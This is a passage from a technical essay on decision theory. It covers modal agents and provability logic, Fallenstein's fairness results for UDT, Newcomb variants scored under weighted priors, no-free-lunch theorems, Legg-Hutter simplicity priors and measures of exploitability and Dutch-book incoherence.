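The other fact concerns sentences that refer to themselves. An equivalence that defines p in terms of itself may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or be satisfied by every sentence, as with p ↔ p. But if p appears on the right only inside boxes, there is always a solution, called a fixed point, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, and p ↔ □p holds only if p is provable.

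*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies this to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection also looks consistent, because "FairBot cooperates" is then a sentence p with p ↔ □p. They also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages.

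### Agents and universes as formulas

Fallenstein represents an agent with two actions as a pair of formulas, A₁ ("the agent takes action 1") and A₂ ("the agent takes action 2"), where GL proves that exactly one is true. A universe is a similar list of formulas, U₁, U₂ and so on, one for each possible outcome, ordered from best to worst. A decision problem is a universe with a blank for the agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a blank for the universe.

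The outcome of a problem can depend on what the agent does, as if the universe ran the agent's program, when A₁ appears outside a box, or on what PA can prove about the agent, when A₁ appears inside one. A theory may mention the universe only inside boxes, because if the agent and the universe each ran the other, neither would finish. With this restriction, the fixed-point result applies to every pairing of a theory with a problem, so each of these "modal" theories takes a definite action and gets a definite outcome in each problem.

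In the simplest formal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's program to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The program then runs again to make the real choice, so one-boxing always yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing always yields $1,000.

Fallenstein calls a problem P *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a and b stand for the actions of any two agents. In words, GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This is automatically true if the problem mentions the agent only outside boxes, so this version of Newcomb's problem qualifies.

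Other problems fail the condition less obviously. Suppose an agent wins a prize if and only if PA proves that it takes action 1. An agent that always takes action 1 wins. Another agent takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so this agent also takes action 1, but PA can't prove that it does, so the agent wins nothing.

### A fair problem against each theory

Exact fairness doesn't rule out problems like the one in which the predictor simulated an FDT agent. For any modal theory T, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem that compares the agent's action with the action T would take in the same problem. For example, an agent might get $1,000 if the two actions match and $2,000 if they differ.

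The fixed-point result allows this definition, even though T's action and the problem depend on each other, because T is allowed to mention the problem only inside boxes. The problem mentions the actual agent only outside boxes, so it is provably extensional. T's followers always match T and get $1,000. If T takes action 1, followers of a theory that always takes action 2 without any reasoning get $2,000.

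Every modal theory does worse than a simple rival in some provably fair problem, so they all fail even a test restricted to fair problems.

### A search that finds the best outcome

A more useful result concerns modal UDT, which Vladimir Slepnev formulated. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it checks the available actions in order. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof that "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof, it takes action 1. Soares and Fallenstein note that a closely related procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it defines a good choice but isn't a practical program.

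In Newcomb's problem, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000. There isn't one. It then looks for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds it, and takes one box.

A proof of "if A then B" can be empty, because the statement is true whenever A is false. If PA proved that the agent won't one-box, it would also prove that one-boxing yields any sum you like. Soares and Fallenstein show that such proofs can make the procedure fail when it is used to advise another program. Suppose a program always picks Low, although High would give the best outcome. PA proves that the program never picks Medium, so the procedure may find an empty proof that Medium gives the best outcome and recommend it.

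An agent that applies the search to itself avoids this trouble. If it found a proof that it wouldn't take some action, it would also have a vacuous proof that the action led to the best outcome, and it might take the action because of that proof. PA would then have proved something false.

### One axiom for each problem

Modal UDT fails in its evil problem because PA is too weak to prove what each action yields. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT is optimal if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. "Optimal" means that no agent gets a better outcome in that problem.

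1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes i. Let φ be the statement that lists all these outcomes. It is true, though PA may be unable to prove it.
2. GL proves that agents who act alike get the same outcome. PA plus φ therefore proves that if the UDT agent takes action i, it gets f(i).
3. Let i\* be the first action on the list that leads to the best achievable outcome. The search will find a proof for i\*, so it stops there at the latest.
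4. If it stopped earlier, the agent would take some other action because of a proof that it led to a better outcome, or to the same outcome with an action earlier on the list. PA and φ are both true, so the agent would really get that outcome. But no better outcome is achievable, and no earlier action leads to the best one.

Every problem has a suitable axiom φ, but no single φ is suitable for all of them, because modal UDT with a fixed φ is a particular modal theory and has an evil problem of its own.

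In the evil problem for UDT with plain PA, the agent can't prove that either action yields $2,000, but it can prove that action 1 yields $1,000, because it always matches itself. So it takes action 1. Neither PA nor PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent can prove that it does this, but PA with the stronger axiom ¬□□⊥ can. This axiom means that PA remains consistent after we add the claim that PA is consistent. UDT with the stronger axiom therefore takes action 2 and gets $2,000, but a critic can then build another evil problem against this version.

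### Does the axiom give away the answer?

The axiom in Fallenstein's proof is a list of payoffs, so we should expect an agent who knows it to choose well. The result still distinguishes between some theories. For example, the alphabetical rule does badly in Newcomb's problem if the options are called "both boxes" and "one box", whatever axioms we supply.

But the standard is too easy to meet if we may choose a new axiom for every problem. Consider a rule that takes action 2 if its axioms prove that PA is consistent, and action 1 otherwise. We can make this rule optimal in any fair problem with two actions by adding the consistency of PA as an axiom when action 2 is better and leaving it out when action 1 is better. The rule doesn't use the payoffs, so its success comes entirely from our choice of axiom.

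A later, stronger version of the theorem removes the need to tailor the axiom to the payoffs. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT is optimal with PA+n for every n ≥ n₀.

This works because φ contains no variables, only boxes, ⊥ and logical connectives. By the normal form theorem, every such formula is equivalent to one built from ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on using "and", "or" and "not". *On GL* (Boolos 2010) describes this theorem as one of the oldest results in provability logic. PA+n disproves every component with at most n boxes, so it settles whether φ is true if n is large enough.

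The rule that looks for a consistency axiom fails the stronger standard, because it takes action 2 for every n ≥ 1, even when action 1 is better. The alphabetical rule also fails, but modal UDT passes. So fair problems allow an exact test that at least one theory passes. However, the test doesn't specify how large n must be, and an agent with a fixed n may face a problem that needs a larger n.

### A definition of fairness that favours CDT

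Fallenstein's results don't directly compare UDT with CDT. That comparison would need a formal account of what an action causes. Sjölander proves a result about CDT using a different condition, that an agent's decision theory affects its utility only through its act. Formally, U(a, d) = U(a), where U(a, d) is the agent's utility if we set its act to a and its decision theory to d from outside.

If this holds and agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theories use, CDT does at least as well, on average across the population, as any theory that has everyone act alike, including EDT. Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise what would happen to that individual rather than the population average. Under the same assumptions, it does at least as well as every other theory. This isn't very surprising because the assumptions give each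 agent a correct list of what each act would yield for them, much as φ does for modal UDT.

Newcomb's problem can violate Sjölander's condition, because changing an agent's theory may change the forecast even if we hold the act fixed. In his analysis, with the usual payoffs, CDT still outperforms EDT there if adopting CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If a good predictor responds to the agent's theory, the increase is far larger, and EDT does better.

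The two definitions therefore classify the standard example differently. Fallenstein compares whole programs, so changing the action also changes what the predictor finds when it runs the program. Sjölander changes only the action and holds the forecast fixed. This is the old dispute about whether a forecast depends on the agent's choice. Exact definitions clarify where the two sides disagree, but they don't show which comparison we should use to judge rationality.

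### Does the rival win only by computing longer?

Another objection is that the evil problems rely on a computational trick. An agent must work out what T does, and then think a little longer, to know which action pays $2,000. If T's follower has ten years to think and the rival has eleven, the rival's success is weak evidence that it reasons better.

This objection suggests a weaker standard, which requires an agent to do at least as well as a rival once the agent knows what the rival chose. Modal UDT meets this standard in that, for any modal theory and any provably extensional problem, if φ is a true axiom from which GL can prove which action the theory takes and what outcome it gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as the theory. This is because modal UDT's search either reaches the rival's action and outcome or stops earlier, at an outcome at least as good.

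Finding a winning rival reliably does take extra computation, as objected, but the rival itself may not compute anything. A theory that always recommends action 2 beats T in the evil problem without using any information about T. So success in one problem is poor evidence that a theory is wise.

Randomising doesn't provide an escape, even if the universe can't observe how the agent's coin lands. Fallenstein's counterexample is a problem like the earlier one with ten boxes. It pays for whichever option T is least likely to choose, and it works with three or more options. It doesn't rule out the weaker standard, because an agent who learned which option the rival takes could take it too.

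That standard is harder to meet if the simulated agent receives the same information. Suppose the opaque box is full only if a simulated UDT agent takes one box after learning that a CDT agent takes both. If the real UDT agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. It can match the CDT agent's payoff only by taking both boxes too, but then the simulation does the same, so the opaque box is empty and each agent gets $1,000.

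The theorem doesn't apply here, because modal UDT can't be given a true axiom stating what its rival wins. From such an axiom, the agent could prove whether the box is full, and therefore what it will do. If it could prove that it would take one box, it could prove vacuously that taking both yields $1,001,000, and would take both. If it could prove that it would take both, it would take one for a similar reason.

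### Being run and being predicted

The optimality theorem also fails for some very simple problems in which the universe predicts the agent without running it. Suppose an agent can do a or not do a, and there are two universes:

- In Universe 1, the agent wins a prize if and only if PA proves that it does a.
- In Universe 2, the agent wins a prize if and only if PA proves that it does not do a.

An agent that always takes action a wins in Universe 1, and one that never takes it wins in Universe 2, but no modal theory wins in both.

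This is because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement of the form □A would be true. A modal theory's action can depend on its universe only through such statements, so the theory would do the same thing in both universes. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory acts the same way in both.

Suppose the theory won both prizes. PA would have to prove that the theory does a in Universe 1 and doesn't do a in Universe 2. PA would therefore prove that the theory acts differently in the two universes, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

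A modal theory can still do a in Universe 1 and refrain in Universe 2, and it would win both prizes if the universes ran its program and looked at the result. But it can't make both choices in a way that PA can prove. Neither universe is provably extensional, because an agent may do the right thing and still lose the prize for being hard to predict. Someone who accepts only strictly fair problems can reject both universes. But many predictors reason about an agent without running it, so that restriction excludes much of what makes prediction interesting.

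The argument can be adapted to universes that rely on PA+100 instead of PA, although a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that some theory could win both prizes there. If PA+100 were inconsistent, PA would prove that it was, and so would prove that both universes always pay. The theory couldn't tell them apart and would act the same way in each. For the universes to award both prizes, PA+100 would therefore have to prove its own consistency.

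The post shows that a predictor with a stronger proof system than the agent can still fail to predict it. The agent's choice may depend on what it can prove about PA+100, and PA+100 can't prove its own consistency. In one such environment, a version of UDT that moves to a stronger system after each failed search does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

A further example shows why the definition requires fairness to be provable. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. PA proves only truths, so every agent that takes action 1 gets $10. But modal UDT with plain PA takes action 2, because PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. This follows because PA also proves that the agent would take action 1 only if PA proved that it wouldn't. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent fixes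 this case, but a critic could design a similar problem for the stronger system.

Prediction creates further obstacles when the other party is also an agent. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, exploits programs that always cooperate, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it does badly against TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

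More generally, if two of these programs ever behave differently, a third can cooperate with one and defect against the other. The third program responds only to its opponent's provable behaviour, so a ban on rewarding particular source code wouldn't exclude it. Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one might expect, since a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally, but they leave open how to formalize this reasoning.

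## Weighting decision problems by a prior

To set TrollBot aside as unlikely is to judge how often an agent will meet each kind of opponent, and another repair to the exploitability test makes such judgements explicit. Give each decision problem i a weight w(i) for how likely or important it is, let the weights add up to 1, and score a theory T by its weighted average result:

Score(T) = Σ w(i) × V(T, i)

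Here V(T, i) is the average amount that followers of T end up with in problem i, and the weights form a prior over problems. A theory whose followers lose a cent in one bizarre situation keeps nearly all of its score. The score also counts missed gains, so the rule of never risking a loss no longer ranks highest.

### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* applies this score to Newcomb's problem and two variants. In Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem, and fills the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. In Newcomb's Apology, it fills the box only if she would take one box there. Her choice in either variant has no bearing on the forecast, so everyone takes both boxes. If the predictor is never wrong, the payoffs are:

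| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (N) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge (R) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology (A) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Multiplying each lead by its weight gives

Score(FDT) − Score(CDT) = 999,000 w(N) − 1,000,000 w(R) + 1,000,000 w(A)

If Revenge and Apology have equal weights, their terms cancel and FDT leads by 999,000 w(N), which is positive whenever Newcomb's problem has any weight. CDT leads if w(R) − w(A) is greater than 0.999 w(N). EDT's followers get the same amounts as FDT's in all three problems, so this comparison can't distinguish the two theories.

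When Newcomb's problem has a small weight, a slight difference between the variants' weights decides which theory wins. With weights of 1% on Newcomb's problem, 50% on Revenge and 49% on Apology, CDT wins by $10. Someone who gives the variants equal weight because she knows nothing about either should not be confident that the true difference is less than one percentage point.

### Which problems are mirror images?

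*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives Revenge and Apology equal weight because they are in some sense symmetrical. It also gives equal weight to unfair problems that reward only followers of CDT and those that reward only followers of FDT. It therefore concludes that only fair problems with limited deception affect the ranking, and that FDT wins many of those.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz instead pairs Revenge with Newcomb's original problem, since one demon favours people disposed to take two boxes and the other favours people disposed to take one. He considers the two equally far-fetched. If we give each a weight of one half and leave out Apology, CDT wins by $500. If we give all three problems equal weight, FDT wins by $333,000. An appeal to symmetry therefore can't settle which theory does better until someone decides which problems belong together.

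There is a reason to prefer the first pairing. In the most direct reversal of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box only if it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes in the problem she faces. An FDT agent who knows this rule takes both and gets $1,001,000, and so does a CDT agent. This reversal doesn't offset FDT's lead in the original, because FDT's advice changes with the rule. In Revenge and Apology, by contrast, the forecast concerns a different problem, so an agent who treats each problem separately can't respond to it.

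Alexander and Hutter (2021) show in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that a scorer can build symmetry into the weights. They pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward becomes an equal punishment. They weight environments by the length of the shortest program that describes them, and use a programming language in which every program must start with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. Changing the keyword turns an environment into its mirror image without changing the program's length, so both get the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly zero. Other languages lack this symmetry, so the scorer has to choose one that has it.

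### Simulated agents with false beliefs

Defenders of FDT can object that Revenge relies on deception. To find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a simulation of her and tells it that it is facing that problem. In fact, its answer determines what the real agent finds in Revenge. An FDT agent who knew this would treat the two answers as a pair:

| Simulated agent, told it faces Newcomb's problem | Real agent takes one box in Revenge | Real agent takes both boxes in Revenge |
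|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

She would take both boxes each time and leave with $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does. According to the post, FDT loses only if the simulated agent doesn't know that Revenge is possible. If we allow such deception, any theory can win. A commenter illustrates this with "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends. If an agent believes option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the payoffs are really reversed, Bad Decision Theory beats CDT, EDT and FDT.

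The same commenter points out a further complication with informed agents. Suppose Newcomb's problem has stakes of $1 and $1,000, Revenge has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion, and the forecast in Revenge depends on what the agent would do in the small Newcomb problem. If she cares equally about both problems, FDT tells her to take both boxes in the small one, since taking one box would gain her $999 but cost her $1 billion in Revenge. FDT's answer to the small problem therefore depends on which other problems are included and how much weight each has.

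This also changes the comparison above, because an FDT agent who knows the weights on N, R and A never scores below a CDT agent across these problems, whatever the weights. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if 999,000 w(N) + 1,000,000 w(A) is at least 1,000,000 w(R). Otherwise she takes both boxes, and her payoffs in all three problems match a CDT agent's.

That result depends on giving the UDT agent the same prior as the scorer, in which case UDT wins almost by definition. If their priors differ, the agent may prepare for the wrong problems. One reader of the post doubts that artificial agents, which might face such predictors, could safely assume that their priors are accurate.

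Revenge doesn't need a deceived simulation either. In Schwarz's version, the demon only has to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, which it could do by reading her published views on decision theory. Nobody would have false beliefs, but a committed one-boxer would still find the box empty.

### No free lunch

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* compares the problem of unrestricted cases to the "no free lunch" theorems about learning and search. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems.

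*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal every morning and predicts which of two ways it will turn out. Over three days there are eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, then whatever happened on the first two days, the third is equally likely to go either way. Every method of prediction therefore has an expected error rate of one half, including predicting the opposite of whatever happened before.

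A similar argument applies to decision theories if some problems pay people according to the theory they follow. If every such problem has an equally weighted counterpart in which the payments for two given theories are swapped, those two theories have the same total. If this holds for every pair, all theories tie.

The argument fails when agents know the payoffs and can respond to them, because symmetrical weights cancel only the differences that agents can't respond to. Suppose one option pays $10 and the other pays nothing, and the $10 option is equally likely to come first or second alphabetically. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option earns $5 on average, while agents that follow CDT, EDT or FDT earn $10.

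The theorems also give no reason to use uniform weights. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under a uniform prior over the possible colours of the sky, the sky would be just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that for a set of equally likely search problems, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if every rearrangement of a problem in the set is also in the set. They argue that the sets people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

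But rejecting the uniform prior doesn't determine which algorithm to use. Wolpert shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems. If one algorithm beats another under some distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. So someone who defends FDT by saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed must also argue that their actual distribution favours FDT.

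### Weighting by simplicity

The best-known attempt to choose weights without studying the world favours simple environments. Legg and Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as a way to measure the intelligence of any agent. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and a policy tells the agent what to do after each possible history. In the version that Leike and Hutter later studied, a policy π has the score

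Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π can expect in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. This is the weighted score from above, with policies in place of theories and computable environments in place of decision problems.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes K by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice matters a great deal for agents that act.

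They first consider a standard that needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that when the environments include all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, however foolish:

1. Suppose a rival policy seems to beat π, by doing better somewhere and worse nowhere. Then there is some history, consistent with both policies, after which they choose different actions.
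2. Construct a "buddy environment" that first reproduces this history. If the agent then does what π would do, the environment pays the maximum reward forever. If she does anything else, it pays nothing forever.
3. This environment is computable even if π is not, because describing it takes only one finite history and one action.
4. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't beat π everywhere after all.

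The buddy environment responds only to what the agent does, so a ban on environments that reward particular theories wouldn't exclude it. It plays the same role as Skalse's boxes, except that Skalse's agent knows the rules, while these policies have to find out what kind of environment they are in. An agent who knew the rules of the buddy environment could take the rewarded action.

Adding simplicity weights ranks the policies, but Leike and Hutter show that almost any policy can rank highest under some reference machine. Their proofs use the fact that mixing a simplicity prior with extra weight on any one environment gives another simplicity prior, for a different reference machine. For example, in one environment, a particular first action leads to the maximum reward forever and every other first action leads to no reward. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight,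 so every policy that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for its own reference machine, can therefore score almost zero on another.

A "dogmatic" prior makes a chosen policy π look good for longer. Leike and Hutter give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but never gives her any reward once she deviates. As long as she follows π, her observations fit this environment exactly as well as a normal one, so they never reduce her confidence in it. With one choice of weights, she remains about 99% confident that deviating would end all reward. The expected value of deviating is then less than 0.01, so she keeps following π as long as she expects more than that from it. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there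 is a reference machine under which it gets almost the maximum score.

One response is to allow only "natural" reference machines. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural". An earlier attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because no stable set of weights exists. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Averaging over machines doesn't help either, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that putting a prior over all the machines leads back to the same class of priors.

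Even with a natural machine, the advantage might be small. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that some search algorithms beat others under a simplicity prior, but that no computable algorithm does much better than random search.

### How much of the ranking comes from the prior

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak conditions, any weighted score over environments is proportional to performance in some single environment. For example, scoring theories on N, R and A is like running a lottery that assigns each agent to one of the three. A critic then chooses the lottery's odds instead of a single constructed case.

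Some comparisons depend on those odds more than others. Whether CDT or FDT wins depends entirely on the weights of problems with predictors. Adding ordinary choices, in which nobody predicts the agent, doesn't change either theory's lead because both give the same advice there.

If the options in N, R and A are called "both boxes" and "one box", the alphabetical rule always takes both boxes and gets exactly what CDT gets there. So if ordinary choices have any weight, CDT beats the alphabetical rule no matter how we divide the remaining weight among N, R and A. We can therefore use the weighted score to show that a rule is bad without making controversial assumptions, but we need such assumptions to rank the serious candidates.

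### When the weights depend on the theory

So far the weights have been the same for every theory. But because of the incentive that Oesterheld and Conitzer stress, a population that adopts CDT would attract people who profit from CDT. Each theory therefore needs its own weights:

Score(T) = Σ w(i, T) × V(T, i)

A simple model shows why this matters. Let g be the exploiter's average gain per offer, c the cost of making an offer, and k a number that says how strongly profit attracts exploiters. If g is greater than c:

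- offers per year = k × (g − c)
- the agent's yearly loss = k × (g − c) × g

If g is no greater than c, nobody makes the offer. Suppose c is $0.05 and k is 100. With a gain of $0.25, as in Adversarial Offer, the agent gets 20 offers a year and loses $5. If the gain doubles to $0.50, she gets 45 offers a year and loses $22.50, whereas with fixed weights her loss would only have doubled.

Feedback can also reverse a ranking. If a blackmailer tries to threaten only people who will pay, but mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If we gave the problem the same weight for everyone by assuming that everybody receives a threat, payers would still lose $1,000 but refusers would lose $1,000,000. Paying looks far better under these fixed weights because they don't account for the blackmailer's attempt to avoid refusers.

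A policy of paying can attract exploiters too. Lying muggers take $100 each time from a UDT agent who believes their offer, so more of them should appear. But she stops paying once she knows that fewer than about 2% of muggers are honest. In Adversarial Offer, a CDT agent buys even though he already knows how accurate the seller is. Feedback therefore harms CDT agents more than UDT agents if their beliefs are accurate.

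A theory's score also depends on how many people follow it. If a scheme to exploit its followers costs $10,000 to design and makes $0.25 per sale, it needs 40,000 sales to break even. An exploitable theory with few followers could therefore get a good score because nobody bothers to exploit them. So anyone choosing a theory for a large population, or for a program that will run in many copies, can't rely on its record among a few people.

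A weighted score is still possible. The scorer can put the prior on exploiters' abilities and costs instead of on decision problems, then work out which problems each theory's followers would face. She still has to choose that prior.

### Where the weights could come from

The most obvious source for the prior is observation. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people play Newcomb-like games all the time, because they offer one another opportunities based on judgements of character, while vengeful demons are rare. The model above partly supports this. A driver who rescues only hitchhikers who will pay makes money from her predictions, but a demon who rewards people for being two-boxers elsewhere gets nothing in return.

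Another comment replies that Newcomb-like problems seem common only if we assume people care about little besides money. People also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person's welfare. A hitchhiker who values keeping her word will pay the driver under CDT too, so her case doesn't help us choose between the theories. To count how often Newcomb-like problems occur, we would need to know what the people in them want. The counts would also reflect the theories people follow now, and could change if people adopted different theories.

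Wolpert considers whether we could learn the distribution by recording how well different methods do on real problems. Drawing conclusions from such records is itself a learning task, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. In practice we assume that future problems will resemble the recorded ones. That is reasonable for common problems, but it helps little with predictors that don't exist yet.

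Designers of artificial agents may have better information, such as whether an agent will run in many copies and whether other parties can read its code. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, such as those whose behaviour a computer program determines. Weights based on a designer's expectations could justify choosing a theory for one system, but a different system might need different weights.

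A simplicity prior seems to favour FDT, but this depends on the language used to describe the problems. A description of Revenge has to include a description of Newcomb's problem, so it is usually longer. If it is 10 bits longer, Revenge gets 1/1,024 of the weight of Newcomb's problem, far less than CDT needs to win. In a language with a short built-in command for Revenge, however, Revenge could have the shorter description and therefore the greater weight.

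It is also unclear why simple problems should matter more. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer simple explanations of what we have observed, but it doesn't imply that the problems an agent will face are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of the principle to define intelligence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that learning requires a non-uniform prior but that standard theory leaves the choice of prior to human designers.

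*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) applies simplicity weights to environments that can simulate the agent. In one example, the agent sees a button in 25% of rooms and gains 1 point for pressing it or loses 1 for leaving it alone. In the other rooms, the agent loses 1 point if it would have pressed a button if there had been one, and gains 1 otherwise. Always pressing averages −0.5 points per room, and never pressing averages 0.5. As before, the overall score depends on the reference machine. For some machines, two agents that behave identically in every situation they reach still get different scores, because rewards depend on what they would have done in situations that never arise.

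### Choices and dispositions

A high score shows that being a certain kind of agent is advantageous, but it doesn't show whether each of that agent's choices is rational. In Revenge, followers of CDT and FDT make the same choice, yet one group gets $1,001,000 and the other gets $1,000. The difference comes from what they would have done in Newcomb's problem, not from how well they chose in Revenge.

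*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers a 2026 critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The critique argues that decision theories are about which choices are rational, and it treats useful dispositions and the design of artificial agents as separate subjects.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a similar division. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover which commitments an agent should make before she knows what she will face. Weights suit the second question because someone who could bind herself today to take one box in any future Newcomb problem would want to know how often she will meet that problem and how often she will meet Revenge. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents could bind themselves in this way. But he says an agent who had done so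 would only be carrying out her earlier plan when the time came, not deciding to take one box.

A causal decision theorist would score choices by holding the contents of the boxes fixed. The FDT agent then forgoes $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and neither agent forgoes anything in Revenge and Apology. CDT leads by 1,000 w(N) on this measure, so it wins under every prior that gives Newcomb's problem any weight.

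## Measuring how much can be taken

Another repair is to measure how much a predictor of a given accuracy can expect to take from a theory's followers per encounter, instead of asking whether anyone can exploit them. This avoids having to estimate how often exploiters will appear. Because the result is an amount, losing a cent no longer counts the same as losing everything.

### Choosing a denominator and a baseline

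Losses in dollars aren't enough to compare the theories, because they depend on the stakes. In Adversarial Offer, a CDT buyer loses $0.25 on average if the seller's forecast is right 75% of the time. In XOR Blackmail, an EDT homeowner loses $990 per termite rumour if the forecast is perfect and 1% of rumours are true. But if the seller in Adversarial Offer charged $10,000 for a box that might hold $30,000, the CDT buyer would lose $2,500 on average. We therefore have to divide each loss by something, such as the agent's wealth, the sum the exploiter asks for or the largest sum at stake.

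| | CDT buyer | EDT homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $0.25 | $990 |
| Share of the sum requested | 25% of $1 | 99% of $1,000 |
| Share of the largest sum at stake | 8.3% of $3 | 0.099% of $1,000,000 |

The homeowner loses about four times as large a share of the sum requested as the buyer does, but the buyer loses about 84 times as large a share of the largest sum at stake. The ranking of the two theories therefore depends on which sum is the denominator.

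The measured loss also depends on what counts as an encounter. If 99% of rumours were true, the homeowner would lose only $10 per rumour, but she would still lose $1,000 per letter, because payers receive letters only when their houses are sound.

A rate needs a baseline too. In counterfactual mugging, for example, whether a UDT agent has lost anything to an honest Omega depends on whether we start counting before or after the coin toss.

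### Dividing a sure loss by the stakes

The same problem arises with Dutch books. Someone whose betting odds break the probability axioms can lose any amount if the bets are large enough, so the size of the loss doesn't show how incoherent the odds are. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment that both sides contribute to. They divide the sure loss by the incoherent person's contribution to get a "rate of loss", or by the opponent's contribution to get a "rate of profit".

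Figures from their later paper, *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), show how the two differ. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win. A bookmaker will pay $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20 for tickets that each pay $1 if the first, second or third horse wins. A gambler can sell him all three tickets or only the first two. Her contribution to each bet is the $1 she may have to pay out minus the price she receives.

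| | All three tickets | The two expensive tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's contribution | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| Most he can get back | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Sure loss | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Gambler's contribution | $1.50 | $0.70 |
| Rate of loss | 33% | 23% |
| Rate of profit | 33% | 43% |

The bookmaker loses more, both in dollars and as a share of what he put in, when the gambler sells him all three tickets. But she earns a better return if she leaves out the third horse, because she would have to risk $0.80 on it to collect $0.20. A different bookmaker who offers $0.50 for each ticket has the same maximum rate of loss, 33%, but a lower maximum rate of profit, also 33%. The two bookmakers are therefore equally incoherent when measured by rate of loss, but the first is more incoherent when measured by rate of profit.

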